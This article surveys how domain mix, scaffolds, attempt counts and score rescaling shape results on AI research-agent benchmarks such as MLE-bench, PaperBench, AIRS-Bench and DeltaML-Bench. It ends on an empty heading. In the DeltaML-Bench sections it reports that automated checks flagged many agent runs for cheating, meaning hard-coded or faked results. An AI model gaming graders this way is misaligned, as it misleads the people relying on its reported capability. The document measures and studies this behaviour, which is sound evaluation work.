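# Domain composition of AI research agent benchmarks and its effect on measured progress

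## AI research agents and the benchmarks that score them

An AI research agent is a language model that can write and run code and works on a research task over many steps without help. The research is nearly always in machine learning. The agent trains models, speeds up programs or tries out ideas, then submits something that a grader can score. This might be model weights, an optimised piece of code or an answer to a question (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026, *AI Research Preference Models*).

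Benchmarks for these agents are suites, or sets of tasks whose combined results are usually seen as a single score. MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench are among the best-known. The tasks can have very little in common. One might be to write a faster program for a graphics chip, another to build a model that predicts house prices from a table, and another to reproduce the experiments in a published paper. Agents do far better on some of these tasks than on others, so the score depends partly on which tasks the benchmark includes.

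### One run from start to finish

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) asks agents to beat the published results on 48 problems from machine-learning papers. One task uses Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs in which a model has to tell similar cars apart. To succeed, the agent must beat the 76.72% accuracy of the original paper's model.

The agent starts with written instructions, the paper as a PDF, the authors' code, the photographs and the target. It works inside a container (a sealed-off software environment) with one Nvidia H100, a GPU for training neural networks, and has six or twelve hours per attempt. Without human help, it reads the code, gets the training script to run, changes something, such as the learning rate, trains the model, checks the score and decides what to change next. Submitting locks the task and ends the attempt. A grading script then runs the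 agent's solution and calculates the percentage improvement over the paper's result, so an accuracy of 80% would score about 4.3. Any result at or below the paper's scores zero.

The next step is to check for cheating. One program searches the code for results that the agent typed in instead of computing, another looks for saved models and training logs, and a language model can read the code to look for faked logic. Under one of the two setups that Moukpe and colleagues tried, these checks flagged 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's twelve-hour runs.

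Other suites keep this outline but change the details, which determine how much feedback an agent gets while it works. AIRS-Bench, the suite that Foster and colleagues used, supplies no starting code. The agent has 24 hours on one GPU to write everything itself and save its predictions to a file. It never sees the true test score, so it has to hold back some training data and test itself on that. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lets agents check that a submission is valid but not how well it scores. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lets the agent call the grader during the run, and caps one of its tasks at 12 hours and $10 of model fees. *MLS-Bench* (2026) lets the agent edit only marked regions of the code and gives it four tools: edit, test, submit and undo.

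### The scaffold

To do any of this, a language model needs a scaffold, the software around it that provides tools, memory and a way of searching for solutions. A simple scaffold repeatedly prompts the model to improve its latest solution. AIRA-dojo, which Foster and colleagues built on, keeps a tree of every solution so far. It picks the solution with the best validation score, has the model improve or debug it, and at the end submits the best solution in the tree.

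The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. With AIDE, a scaffold made for Kaggle, the model reached medal standard in 8.7% of them. With two general-purpose scaffolds, it did so in 4.4% and 0.8%. This was partly because the general-purpose scaffolds tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model until the 24 hours ran out or it had produced 500 solutions.

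Changing the scaffold can even reverse the ranking of two models. In six-hour runs with a standard scaffold, Moukpe and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 beat the published result 24.5% of the time and GPT-5 only 9.4%. With a scaffold that searches many solutions, GPT-5 came out ahead, 33.9% to 30.2%. Scaffolds still affect the scores of stronger models. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when an OpenAI-specific adapter preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on unfamiliar games, not on research. Comparing domains therefore requires holding the scaffold fixed.

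### Domain and task form

A task's domain is its technical subject, such as vision or reinforcement learning. Its form is whether the agent must improve a given score, replicate a known result, or do open-ended research, such as finding a new method.

A task's domain and the ability it tests vary independently. Three tasks about images, for example, test quite different abilities. In the Stanford Cars task, the agent has to improve a score. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests replication. One of its 20 papers describes a way to make the image encoder of a vision-language model more robust to attack, and the agent has to rebuild the experiments from the paper without looking at the original code. Garikaparthi and colleagues test whether an agent can come up with a new method. They took a paper on matching images with text, removed its technique from the code, and left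 the data, the grading scripts and the older techniques in place. The agent's method has to beat those older techniques.

Some benchmark makers already sort tasks on two axes, though not always the two used here. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) sorts them by research scenario and by the scope of the agent's work.

In practice, a task's subject and form are correlated. Kernel tasks nearly always involve improving a score, because speed is easy to measure. If agents do well on kernels and badly on replication, that difference alone can't show whether the subject or the form is responsible.

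### Six kinds of task

Six kinds of task come up again and again in this field. Five are domains and the last is a form.

In GPU-kernel optimization tasks, the agent gets a working kernel and must make it faster without changing what it computes. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a GPU. On a kernel task in its in-house suite, Anthropic recorded a best speedup of 252-fold for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and estimated that a 200-fold speedup would take a person about eight hours.

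In tabular, Kaggle-style modelling, the data are rows and columns, such as patient records or house sales, and the agent trains a model to predict a missing column. Such models usually train quickly, which leaves time for many experiments. The label "Kaggle-style" is imprecise, because the Kaggle contests in MLE-bench also cover images, text and signals.

Vision tasks have a model classify images, outline the objects in them or detect anomalies. One DeltaML-Bench task is about detecting industrial defects.

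Language-model training tasks aim either to produce better models or to make training more efficient. In Anthropic's version, the agent is given a program that trains a small language model on a CPU and has to make it run faster. An expert's solution ran 4 times as fast as the original program, and Claude Opus 4.5's ran 16.5 times as fast.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with a reward for doing well. In another of Anthropic's tasks, the research agent has to train a four-legged robot to move by writing the program that trains a second agent.

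In paper replication tasks, the agent reads a paper and writes code that reproduces its results. In PaperBench, the graders run that code on a fresh machine and mark it against a detailed list of requirements that one of the paper's authors helped to write. The papers come from 12 research topics, including reinforcement learning, so a task based on a reinforcement learning paper would fit in both the "replication" and "reinforcement learning" rows of a table that had both.

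### From raw results to a headline score

People usually report a suite's result as a single number, the headline score. Each task yields a raw metric, such as an accuracy, an error or a running time. Because an accuracy can't be averaged with a running time, the benchmark's makers either rescale each result, usually between a baseline and a reference solution, or mark it as a pass or fail against a set threshold. They then average over the tasks.

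The middle step can be done in several ways. Suppose an agent raises accuracy on Stanford Cars from 76.72% to 77%. If the pass mark is "better than the paper", the agent succeeds completely, but its relative improvement is 0.4%. Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by the score of the paper's own solution, which would give 1.004, where 1 means parity. MLE-bench uses a pass mark set at the standard of a Kaggle bronze medal. AIRS-Bench rescales scores so that 0 is the worst score any tested agent got and 1 is the best published result.

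Averaging also hides how much of the improvement comes from a few tasks. In every setup that Moukpe and colleagues tested, the five tasks with the largest gains, out of 48, supplied at least 58% of the total improvement. Replacing a handful of tasks could therefore change the average substantially.

Scores also depend on how many attempts count. Best-of-k scoring uses an agent's best result from k attempts at the same task. OpenAI's o1-preview reached medal standard in 16.9% of the MLE-bench competitions with one attempt each. Chan and colleagues estimated that with eight attempts it would do so at least once in 34.1%. The gap between two agents can also change depending on whether their best or average results are compared. On a code-retrieval task in *AIRA_2* (2026), where 100 stands for the best published result, the new agent's best run scored 91 and a rival's best scored 63, while their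 averages were 75 and 23. Whether a model passes can also depend on the scoring method. On one of Anthropic's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a best score of 0.975 against a threshold of 0.9, but its mean score was below the threshold.

A task is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Anthropic described the suite with the kernel and robot tasks as "saturated or close to saturated" when it tested Claude Opus 4.5. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, recent models had beaten the best human results on many of the company's automated research tasks, and it no longer ran those tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had the same problem when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model can do.

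Once tests saturate, developers rely on more subjective evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic based its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of its entry-level researchers primarily on a survey of 16 staff.

### The question of the mix

The domain mix of a suite is the share of its tasks, or of its scoring weight, that each domain holds. A different mix may change the conclusion drawn about the same agents. On DeltaML-Bench, GPT-5 with the better of its two scaffolds beat the published result in 58.3% of its six-hour runs on tabular tasks and in 17.9% on tasks about graphs and molecules. More tabular tasks and fewer graph and molecule tasks would have raised its overall score without any change in the agent.

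AI companies have used scores on such benchmarks to judge how close their models are to automating AI research. Anthropic's safety policy, for instance, sets a threshold at a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. A set of neatly defined tasks represents their work poorly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own benchmark. Kaggle contests come with clean data and a clear metric, whereas in AI research, working out the data and the metric is part of the problem.

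METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in September 2026, show how much the choice of tasks can affect measured performance. The model did strikingly well on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, though METR thought its training might have targeted similar tasks. It performed below expert level on Sunlight, where the agent does open-ended research and writes a report. The speedrun alone would have given METR little sign of this weakness. METR also suspects that feedback in much real AI research is sparser and takes more resources to get than in most evaluations. If so, the speedrun is less typical of real research than Sunlight is.

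In November, METR (2026) published its view that the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. The evidence for the step up was again mainly the speedrun, along with information from Anthropic.

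## What the main benchmarks contain

About half the tasks in MLE-bench and DeltaML-Bench involve images, while AIRS-Bench has no image tasks. RE-Bench consists of language-model and coding tasks. PaperBench includes reinforcement learning, which is absent from MLE-bench and AIRS-Bench. A model that improved only on image tasks would therefore score higher on MLE-bench and DeltaML-Bench but not on AIRS-Bench or RE-Bench.

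| Suite | Tasks | Share by domain | Task form | Time and hardware | How scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 75 | Images 52%, text 21%, tabular 15%, audio 5%, multimodal 5%, radio signals 1% | Improve a score | 24 hours, one A10 GPU | Share of attempts that reach Kaggle medal standard |
| RE-Bench | 7 | Language-model pretraining and coding 100% | Improve a score | 1–12 hours, with more than an hour of GPU time | Pass or fail in METR's run logs |
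| PaperBench | 20 | Language models 20%, deep reinforcement learning 20%, probabilistic methods 15%, other topics 45% | Replicate a paper | No limit for the agent; its code then runs on one A10 GPU for up to 12 hours | Weighted share of requirements met, averaged over papers |
| AIRS-Bench | 20 | Text 45%, molecules and proteins 25%, time series 15%, code 10%, mathematics 5% | Improve a score | 24 hours, one H200 GPU | 0 for the worst result by any agent, 1 for the best published result |
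| DeltaML-Bench | 48 | Vision 48%; other domains, including tabular data, graphs and molecules, 52% | Improve a score | 6 or 12 hours, one H100 GPU | Percentage improvement on the paper's result |

The suites differ more in subject than in type of task. The agent has to improve a score in 150 of these 170 tasks and replicate a paper in the other 20, which are all from PaperBench.

FML-bench spreads 18 tasks over ten domains, while all 20 tasks in InnovatorBench involve research on language models.

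### Counting MLE-bench

In slides for a conference talk, Chan and colleagues wrote that the Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench are "not all XGBoost", referring to a popular program for modelling tabular data. They were responding to the impression that a benchmark drawn from Kaggle is mostly about tabular data. *Praxist* (2026), which tests an agent on MLE-bench, lists tabular modelling first among the benchmark's subjects.

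In *Towards Adaptive ML Benchmarks*, Jia, Qian and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label Kaggle contests by data type. Their list includes 74 of the 75 contests in MLE-bench: 39 image, 16 text, 11 tabular, 4 audio and 4 multimodal (combining types of data). The missing contest is a search for signs of alien technology in radio-telescope data.

GPT-4o's labels could be wrong, but 22 of them can be checked against the categories that Chan and colleagues give for the easiest competitions in MLE-bench's code repository. The two sets of labels agree on 20. GPT-4o labelled the other two competitions multimodal, while Chan and colleagues label one, about the properties of transparent conductors, as tabular and the other, about which online requests for free pizza succeed, as text classification. Even if all four multimodal competitions and the radio-telescope one counted as tabular, the tabular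 total would be 16, or 21% of the suite.

The label "tabular" also covers more than ordinary tables. Of the 11 contests in that category, one on taxi fares and two practice competitions use ordinary tables, but others use brain recordings, readings from volcano sensors or smartphone location data. Twelve of the image contests use medical images, such as chest X-rays and tissue samples, which is one more than the total number of tabular contests. Another eight image contests are about plants.

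The mix also changes with difficulty. Chan and colleagues put a competition in the low tier if an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding model training time, and in the high tier if it would take over ten. Jia and colleagues label ten of the 15 high-tier competitions as image, four as tabular, one as multimodal and none as text. The 22 low-tier competitions, which form a suite called MLE-bench Lite that is cheaper to run, include five text competitions. Reporting only a Lite score therefore changes the subject matter tested as well as the difficulty.

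The repository lists known problems with 11 of the 75 tasks. In four, information available to the agent reveals the answers or makes a near-perfect score trivial. In three others, the top and median human scores are so close that a tiny difference can decide a medal. Two of those three are among the four Lite tasks that Chan and colleagues classify as tabular. They have postponed the repairs to a second version because fixing the tasks now would invalidate scores already on the leaderboard.

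These faults matter more as scores rise. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports an agent that reached medal standard in 70.2% of attempts across all 75 competitions. With so many tasks within reach, a few broken or crowded contests could account for more of the remaining differences between agents.

### The other suites

RE-Bench is much smaller and narrower. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table of results taken from METR's run logs, covers seven environments and 37 models. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri et al., 2026) describes the seven as language-model pretraining and coding tasks and reports 71 human attempts at them. If all tasks have equal weight, one RE-Bench environment makes up 14% of the average, compared with 1.3% for one MLE-bench competition. RE-Bench also has little room left to measure progress, because Claude Opus 4.6 has a 97% success rate in the Stanford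 table.

PaperBench lists each of its 20 papers under the topic it had at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Four are on language models, four on deep reinforcement learning and three on probabilistic methods. The remaining nine are spread across eight other topics, including robustness, generative models and transfer learning.

The topic labels undercount papers on some subjects. At least five papers are about language models, including one on predicting which examples a language model will forget, which is labelled "Deep Learning: Everything Else". At least two of the nine are about vision, although no topic has that name.

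Each paper counts equally towards PaperBench's headline score, however many entries its grading rubric has. If each entry counted equally instead, the mix of topics would be very different. One paper on physics-informed neural networks, which are used to solve physical equations, has 2,551 entries, or 23% of the total. The four papers classified under language models together have 908, or 8%.

AIRS-Bench focuses on text more than the other suites do. Of its 20 tasks, four are about answering questions, three about extracting or matching text, and two about classifying it. Five involve molecules and proteins, three forecast time series, two are about code, and one is a set of mathematical word problems.

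AIRS-Bench's scoring gives extra weight to progress near a perfect score. Lupidi and colleagues take the negative logarithm of each score's distance from a perfect score before rescaling. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy then counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%, because each step removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors.

For example, the best published accuracy on the word problems is 94.2%. Suppose the worst agent gets 50% and another gets 90%. On a linear scale from the worst agent to the best published result, the second agent would score 0.90. With the logarithm, it scores 0.75, because it makes nearly twice as many errors as the best published system.

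In DeltaML-Bench, 23 of the 48 tasks are about vision. This share is close to that of MLE-bench, even though DeltaML-Bench takes its tasks from research papers instead of Kaggle. AIRS-Bench also draws on published machine learning results, but its mix of domains is very different from DeltaML-Bench's.

### How selection produces the mix

A benchmark's mix of domains depends first on where its makers look for tasks. For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They dropped the Community Competitions, whose quality Kaggle checks less rigorously, leaving 586. They screened these by hand and chose 75 for the benchmark, plus seven for developing agents. At least two machine-learning engineers approved each selection.

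They applied nine criteria:

- Winning a medal must require skills relevant to modern machine learning.
- The description must be clear enough to make the task solvable.
- The grader must be able to compute the metric locally.
- The competition must have finished.
- The dataset must not be in wide use outside Kaggle.
- The training and test data must come from the same distribution.
- The submission must be a CSV file, which is a plain-text table, or code that produces one.
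- The task must not need downloads from other websites.
- The dataset's licence must allow its use.

None of these criteria sets a quota for any subject, so the large share of image contests comes partly from Kaggle, whose contests reflect what hospitals, companies and researchers wanted solved. The first criterion may also have reduced the share of tabular contests, since the best methods for tables are often older than those for images and text.

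The CSV rule has a clearer effect on which tasks MLE-bench includes. It suits contests in which the agent predicts a label for each photograph or a number for each row, but not tasks that produce a robot controller or a faster GPU kernel. MLE-bench has no tasks of those last two kinds.

The rule about training and test data exists because Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest ends. Chan and colleagues therefore had to make new tests, usually by setting aside 10% of the training data, which works only when the original training and test sets are meant to resemble each other. The rule excludes contests where conditions change between training and use, although such changes are a research subject in their own right and the topic of one of PaperBench's 20 papers.

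The rule against widely used datasets is meant to prevent memorised answers. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model could recite several rows of data from Kaggle's *Titanic* contest. But the rule also excludes the standard datasets researchers use to compare methods, such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Lupidi and colleagues built AIRS-Bench from datasets with leaderboards on Papers with Code, a website that tracked the best published results. They required a best result from between 2020 and 2025, an available dataset, and separate training and test data. They created about 100 tasks from roughly 85 papers and datasets, then kept 20 to make the suite manageable and accurate. None of the final tasks uses images, although the stated criteria don't exclude them.

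The agent receives neither the record-holding paper's method nor its score. This stops it from copying the answer during a run, but doesn't remove what the underlying model learned about the paper in training. Obscure datasets protect better against the model recalling published results than familiar ones do, but they are less like what researchers use.

For DeltaML-Bench, Moukpe and colleagues selected 48 papers from about 380 candidates. Each paper's code had to start training on one GPU after 15 to 20 minutes of set-up, and the training had to finish within 24 hours. These requirements favour papers with tidy code and fairly small models. Agents have six or twelve hours, so they may not have time for one full training run on the slowest tasks.

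PaperBench uses only papers that ICML selected for an oral or spotlight presentation in 2024, narrowed down by suitability. Its mix of topics therefore depends partly on the conference's choices. Each paper also needed an author willing to help write the grading rubric, which took several weeks per paper.

Jia and colleagues, who criticised MLE-bench for its uneven coverage, deliberately balanced their own small suite of 18 contests, with three each for text, tables, images, audio, graphs and multimodal data. Each group has one easy, one medium and one hard contest. Equal shares are still a choice, however, and need not match each data type's share of research. The tasks are also all competitions with a fixed measure of success, so they have the same form.

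### Why the curators chose these rules

One reason to keep suites small is the computing resources they require. One pass through MLE-bench takes up to 1,800 GPU hours, since each of the 75 attempts can last a day. In one such pass, o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens (pieces of text) and 15 million output tokens. Chan and colleagues recommend at least three passes because an agent's results vary from run to run. They offer Lite partly to reduce these demands. Its data take up 158 gigabytes, compared with 3.3 terabytes for the full suite.

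Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 agents on the 20 tasks in AIRS-Bench. They ran each task at least ten times for 24 hours each, which took at least 4,800 GPU-hours per agent. Keeping all of the roughly 100 tasks they had built would have raised this to about 24,000 GPU-hours per agent.

Curators also want grading that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In MLE-bench and AIRS-Bench, a short program compares the agent's predictions with the correct answers. It gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run. Grading is expensive without such a program. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at replicating a paper, so they used a language model instead, which cost about $66 per attempt.

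The remaining reason is that Kaggle's leaderboards allow comparison with many human results at no extra cost. Chan and colleagues apply Kaggle's own medal rules to these leaderboards. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 40% in a contest with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 in one with 250 to 999 teams, and the top 10% in one with 1,000 or more. A perfect score would require medals in 75 competitions, and only nine people had won medals in at least that many when the benchmark came out.

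AIRS-Bench and DeltaML-Bench use the best or original published result as their human reference. This is cheaper than hiring experts, but it measures something different. A published record is the best result the curators could find, perhaps after years of work by many groups, while a Kaggle medal means doing better than most entrants.

These reasons all favour tasks that somebody has already done, since leaderboards and published scores come from contests people entered and experiments they finished. Using existing results makes a benchmark easier to build and interpret, but it leaves little room for questions that nobody has answered.

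### What the rules leave out

**Large training runs.** MLE-bench, AIRS-Bench and DeltaML-Bench all give the agent one GPU, and PaperBench uses one to rerun the agent's code. None can test whether an agent can manage a training run across thousands of chips, where machines fail and a mistake can waste a lot of money. Lupidi and colleagues suspect that some AIRS-Bench tasks would have benefited from more time or computing power, but they kept the same limits for every task.

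Agents may not use even the hardware they are given. When Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on MLE-bench without a GPU, it reached medal standard in 9.1% of attempts, about the same as the 8.7% it managed with one. With two GPUs the figure was 10.2%, a difference within the margin of error, and they found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs they read. GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger agent might get more out of the extra hardware. Still, the result suggests that many of the medals GPT-4o could win depended little on computing power.

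In PaperBench, too, agents used much less computing time than the tasks allowed. Starace and colleagues estimate that a replication would take an expert at least several days. They allow the finished code 12 hours to run, but the agents' code ran for 5.5 minutes on average. The short run time may be why Lupidi and colleagues class PaperBench's tasks as lasting under an hour, even though the benchmark sets no time limit for the agent.

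Each AIRS-Bench task consists of a problem, a dataset and a metric, and MLE-bench includes only competitions that a program can grade. These requirements exclude work such as explaining why a model behaves strangely or deciding whether a surprising result is a bug. PaperBench is less restrictive than the others because its grading rubrics can give credit for a correct method as well as a matching number. But people can write those rubrics only because the paper's results are already known.

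In all five suites in the table, the curators choose the problems the agent works on. Lupidi and colleagues say that AIRS-Bench covers the full research cycle, including coming up with hypotheses. This fairly describes how the agent looks for a method, since it has no starting code and may combine ideas in new ways, but the agent does not decide which problem is worth a day of GPU time. Scores on these suites therefore do not reflect how well an agent chooses problems.

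The gaps in subject matter are easier to fill than these gaps in form. Chan and colleagues called for more tests based on the work of researchers who train large language models, and RE-Bench and InnovatorBench move in that direction. But even a benchmark made up entirely of language-model research can give the agent a question that its makers have already chosen, as long as they need a result they can grade.

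## How the mix of tasks changes an average

A suite's headline score is usually a weighted average. Suppose an agent's mean score in domain d is s_d, and the domain holds a share w_d of the total weight. The headline score is then

S = Σ w_d s_d

where Σ means adding up over all the domains, and the weights sum to 1. If every task counts equally, a domain's weight is its share of the tasks. If the suite's makers average within each domain first and then across domains, every domain has the same weight, however few tasks it contains. The choice matters only because scores differ between domains. An agent that scores 40% in every domain scores 40% overall under any weights.

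### One set of runs, three averages

DeltaML-Bench gives a sense of how large the effect can be, because Moukpe and colleagues report how often agents beat the published result in each domain. They tested two models with two scaffolds and gave each combination four six-hour runs per task, for 192 runs in all. The standard scaffold, Modular, has separate modules that manage the prompt, generate a response, check it and carry out the action. The other, ARG, searches a tree of solutions, following several branches at once, backtracking from poor ones and analysing failures before trying to fix them. The table shows success rates with ARG.

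| | Tasks | Weight by task | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Tabular and other | 9 | 19% | 58.3% | 52.8% | +5.5 |
| Time series | 8 | 17% | 40.6% | 18.8% | +21.8 |
| Vision | 23 | 48% | 23.9% | 26.1% | −2.2 |
| Graphs and molecules | 7 | 15% | 17.9% | 17.9% | 0 |
| **All tasks equally** | 48 | | 33.9% | 30.2% | +3.7 |
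| **Five domains equally** | 48 | | 48.1% | 43.1% | +5.0 |
| **Four domains equally, without language** | 47 | | 35.2% | 28.9% | +6.3 |

Averaging by domain instead of by task raises GPT-5's score from 33.9% to 48.1% for the same runs. Nearly all of the increase comes from one news summarisation task, in which both models succeeded every time. It is the only language task, so its weight rises from 2% to 20%. Without it, the equal-domain average is 35.2%. Weighting domains equally stops a domain with many tasks from dominating the score, but it can also give a single task as much weight as 23 others combined.

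GPT-5's overall lead over Claude comes entirely from time-series tasks. The rates in the table imply that it had seven more successful runs there, which is also its margin over the whole suite. Its two extra successes on tabular tasks cancel out Claude's two extra on vision. Without the eight time-series tasks, both models would score 32.5%.

### Separating progress from a change of mix

When two headline scores come from different dates or different suites, the difference between them splits into two parts:

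change in S = Σ (average w_d × change in s_d) + Σ (average s_d × change in w_d)

Each average is the midpoint of the two values being compared. The first sum is the part of the change due to better scores, and the second is the part due to different weights. Together they equal the total exactly.

Suppose someone compares Claude's 30.2%, averaged by task, with GPT-5's 48.1%, averaged by domain. The apparent improvement is 17.9 points, but part of it comes from weighting the domains differently. In time series, GPT-5 scores 21.8 points higher and the mean of the domain's two weights is 0.183, so better scores there account for 4.0 points. Across all domains, better scores account for 4.3 points and the different weights for 13.6, about three-quarters of the apparent improvement.

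This calculation needs scores for the same domains on both sides of the comparison, and these aren't always available. Foster and colleagues used 40 unreleased AIRS-Bench tasks based on images, video and audio to develop their method. Adding those to the 20 public tasks would cut the share of text tasks from 45% to 15%, and earlier agents would have no published image scores for comparison. Someone would have to run the old agents on the new tasks or keep reporting the original 20 separately. The calculation also assumes that tasks within a domain stay equally hard. If a new suite has harder vision tasks, the lower scores will look like worse performance.

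### When two models can change places

Reweighting domains can reverse the order of two models only if each leads in at least one domain. The gap between the average scores of models A and B is Σ w_d (a_d − b_d), where w_d is the weight of domain d and a_d and b_d are the models' scores in it. If A is ahead or level in every domain, no term is negative, so no set of weights puts B ahead. If each model leads in at least one domain, giving nearly all the weight to a domain where one model leads puts that model ahead.

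If a suite has only two domains, and model A leads by p points in one while model B leads by q points in the other, B has the higher average once its domain holds more than p/(p + q) of the weight. In a suite made up of DeltaML-Bench's vision and time-series tasks, Claude would overtake GPT-5 only if vision had more than 91% of the weight. Claude's lead in vision is also only two runs out of 92, which could easily be chance.

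*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) compares language models as graders of text in eight languages and finds that 7 of 15 pairs of models rank differently depending on the language. GPT-4o leads GPT-5.4 by 35.6 points in English but trails it by 11.3 in Spanish. In a test using only those two languages, GPT-5.4 would have the higher average if Spanish had more than 76% of the weight.

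### The influence of a few tasks and of the scaffold

Moukpe and colleagues' other measure, the average percentage improvement over the published results, depends heavily on a few tasks. In the most extreme setup, five of the 48 tasks account for 97.8% of the total improvement. In six of the eight setups, the median task shows no improvement.

GPT-5's average improvement with ARG in six-hour runs was 10.3%. A task based on intensive-care records averaged 96%, and without it the overall average would be 8.5%. A video-summarisation task averaged 73% even though only one of its four runs succeeded. That run must have reached nearly four times the published score, and it adds 1.5 points to the average of 192 runs.

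Changing the scaffold moved scores as much as changing the domain. Switching GPT-5 from Modular to ARG raised its success rate on time series from 6.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 34 points, which is also the gap between its tabular and vision results with ARG. The same switch raised Claude's success rate by 28 points on tabular tasks but lowered it by 6 on time series. With Modular, Claude led GPT-5 by 20.7 points in vision and 17.9 in graphs and molecules, but both leads nearly disappeared with ARG. An apparent weakness in one domain may therefore come from the scaffold as much as from the model.

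The Modular results warrant more caution than the ARG results. Moukpe and colleagues' checks flagged a third of Claude's six-hour Modular runs for cheating, and none of the ARG runs. Their detailed tables are also inconsistent in places. For Claude with Modular on a California house-price task, one table lists no successful runs, while another lists an average improvement of 34.6%. The six-hour ARG figures have no such inconsistencies.

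The number and length of attempts also affect the score. GPT-5 with ARG succeeded in 33.9% of runs when it had four six-hour runs per task, and in 49.0% when it had two 12-hour runs. But the share of tasks it solved at least once fell from 62.5% to 56.2%. Either measure could serve as the headline score, and the choice determines which setup looks better.

### Rescaling as a hidden weight

Tasks with equal weights can still have very unequal influence on an average. DeltaML-Bench, for example, measures improvement as a percentage of a paper's result. If the metric is an error, a perfect solution improves on the paper by 100%. If it is an accuracy, the maximum improvement depends on the paper's result. A task on recognising gestures from wireless signals starts at 93.94%, so a perfect solution would improve on it by just 6.5%. The news-summarisation task starts at 27.4 out of 100 on a measure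 of overlap with reference summaries, which leaves room for an improvement of 265%.

AIRS-Bench's logarithmic scale, which favours progress near perfection, is another. Lupidi and colleagues calculate the normalised score of a raw result s as

(φ(s) − φ(worst)) / (φ(record) − φ(worst)), where φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − best possible|

Here "worst" is the poorest result from any run by any tested agent, and "record" is the best published result. In a forecasting task, for example, a perfect forecast might have an error of 0, the worst run an error of 100 and the record an error of 1. An agent with an error of 10 would score 0.91 on a linear scale. It scores 0.50 on the logarithmic scale, because its error is a tenth of the worst run's and ten times the record's.

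Lupidi and colleagues also rescored the same runs on a linear scale. The average over all agents and tasks rises from 0.21 on the logarithmic scale to 0.33 on the linear one. The average for the five tasks on molecules and proteins rises from 0.30 to 0.60, while the average for the other 15 rises from 0.18 to 0.24. The five tasks have a quarter of the weight on both scales, but they account for 36% of the total score on the logarithmic scale and 45% on the linear one. The task with the highest average also changes, from classifying pairs of sentences to predicting a property of small molecules.

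The scale also depends on which agents were tested. On the sentence-pair task, the record is 90.5% accuracy. If the worst run had scored 50%, an agent with 80% would get a normalised score of 0.55. If a new agent then scored 33%, the first agent's normalised score would rise to 0.62, even though its accuracy hadn't changed. The gaps between the earlier agents' scores on that task would shrink by 15%, so the task would count for less in their ranking. Keeping the worst score fixed when new agents are added would prevent this.

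The choice between averaging scores and counting wins can change which agent comes first. Lupidi and colleagues calculated Elo ratings, which depend on how often one agent beats another, not by how much. With the same scaffold, gpt-oss-120b has the highest average score (0.402, against 0.391 for o3-mini), but o3-mini has the higher Elo rating (1146 against 1122), though both gaps are small.

### Saturated tasks

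A saturated task still counts toward the average but can add little or nothing to further gains. If tasks with half the weight are already at their ceiling, a 20-point gain on the rest raises the average by only 10 points. The average then rises more slowly even if agents are improving as fast as before on the unsolved tasks. Tasks that are far too hard have a similar effect. Two of the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks, on financial questions and on writing code, had average scores of 0.00 in Lupidi and colleagues' tests.

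*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) points out that a ceiling on scores gives extra influence to the tasks with the most room for improvement, and suggests a geometric mean as one remedy. AIRS-Bench's logarithm is another, since an agent can score above 1 by beating the record, but it can overcorrect. On the sentence-pair task, again assuming a worst run of 50%, an accuracy of 99% would score 2.4 and 99.9% would score 3.7. One nearly perfect task could then outweigh several on which the agent had made no progress.

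The room for improvement on AIRS-Bench is already shrinking. The best of the 14 agents that Lupidi and colleagues tested averaged 0.40. Foster and colleagues' agent, which used a newer model, averaged 0.684, and 0.729 once they added a way of choosing which experiments to run.

Another option is to reduce the weight of saturated tests. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) does this by comparing models in pairs and giving more weight to tests that separate them well. This keeps the ranking informative, but the weights change as models improve, so scores from different dates measure different mixes of tests.

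Choosing tasks of medium difficulty can also preserve agents' rankings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds that rankings on a subset chosen this way have an average rank correlation of 0.94 with those on the full benchmark, where 1 means the same order. The lowest correlation was 0.87, compared with 0.54 for random subsets. But the method doesn't account for subject matter. Applied to DeltaML-Bench with these two agents, it would remove the only language task, because both agents always succeed at it.

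### Averages and bottlenecks

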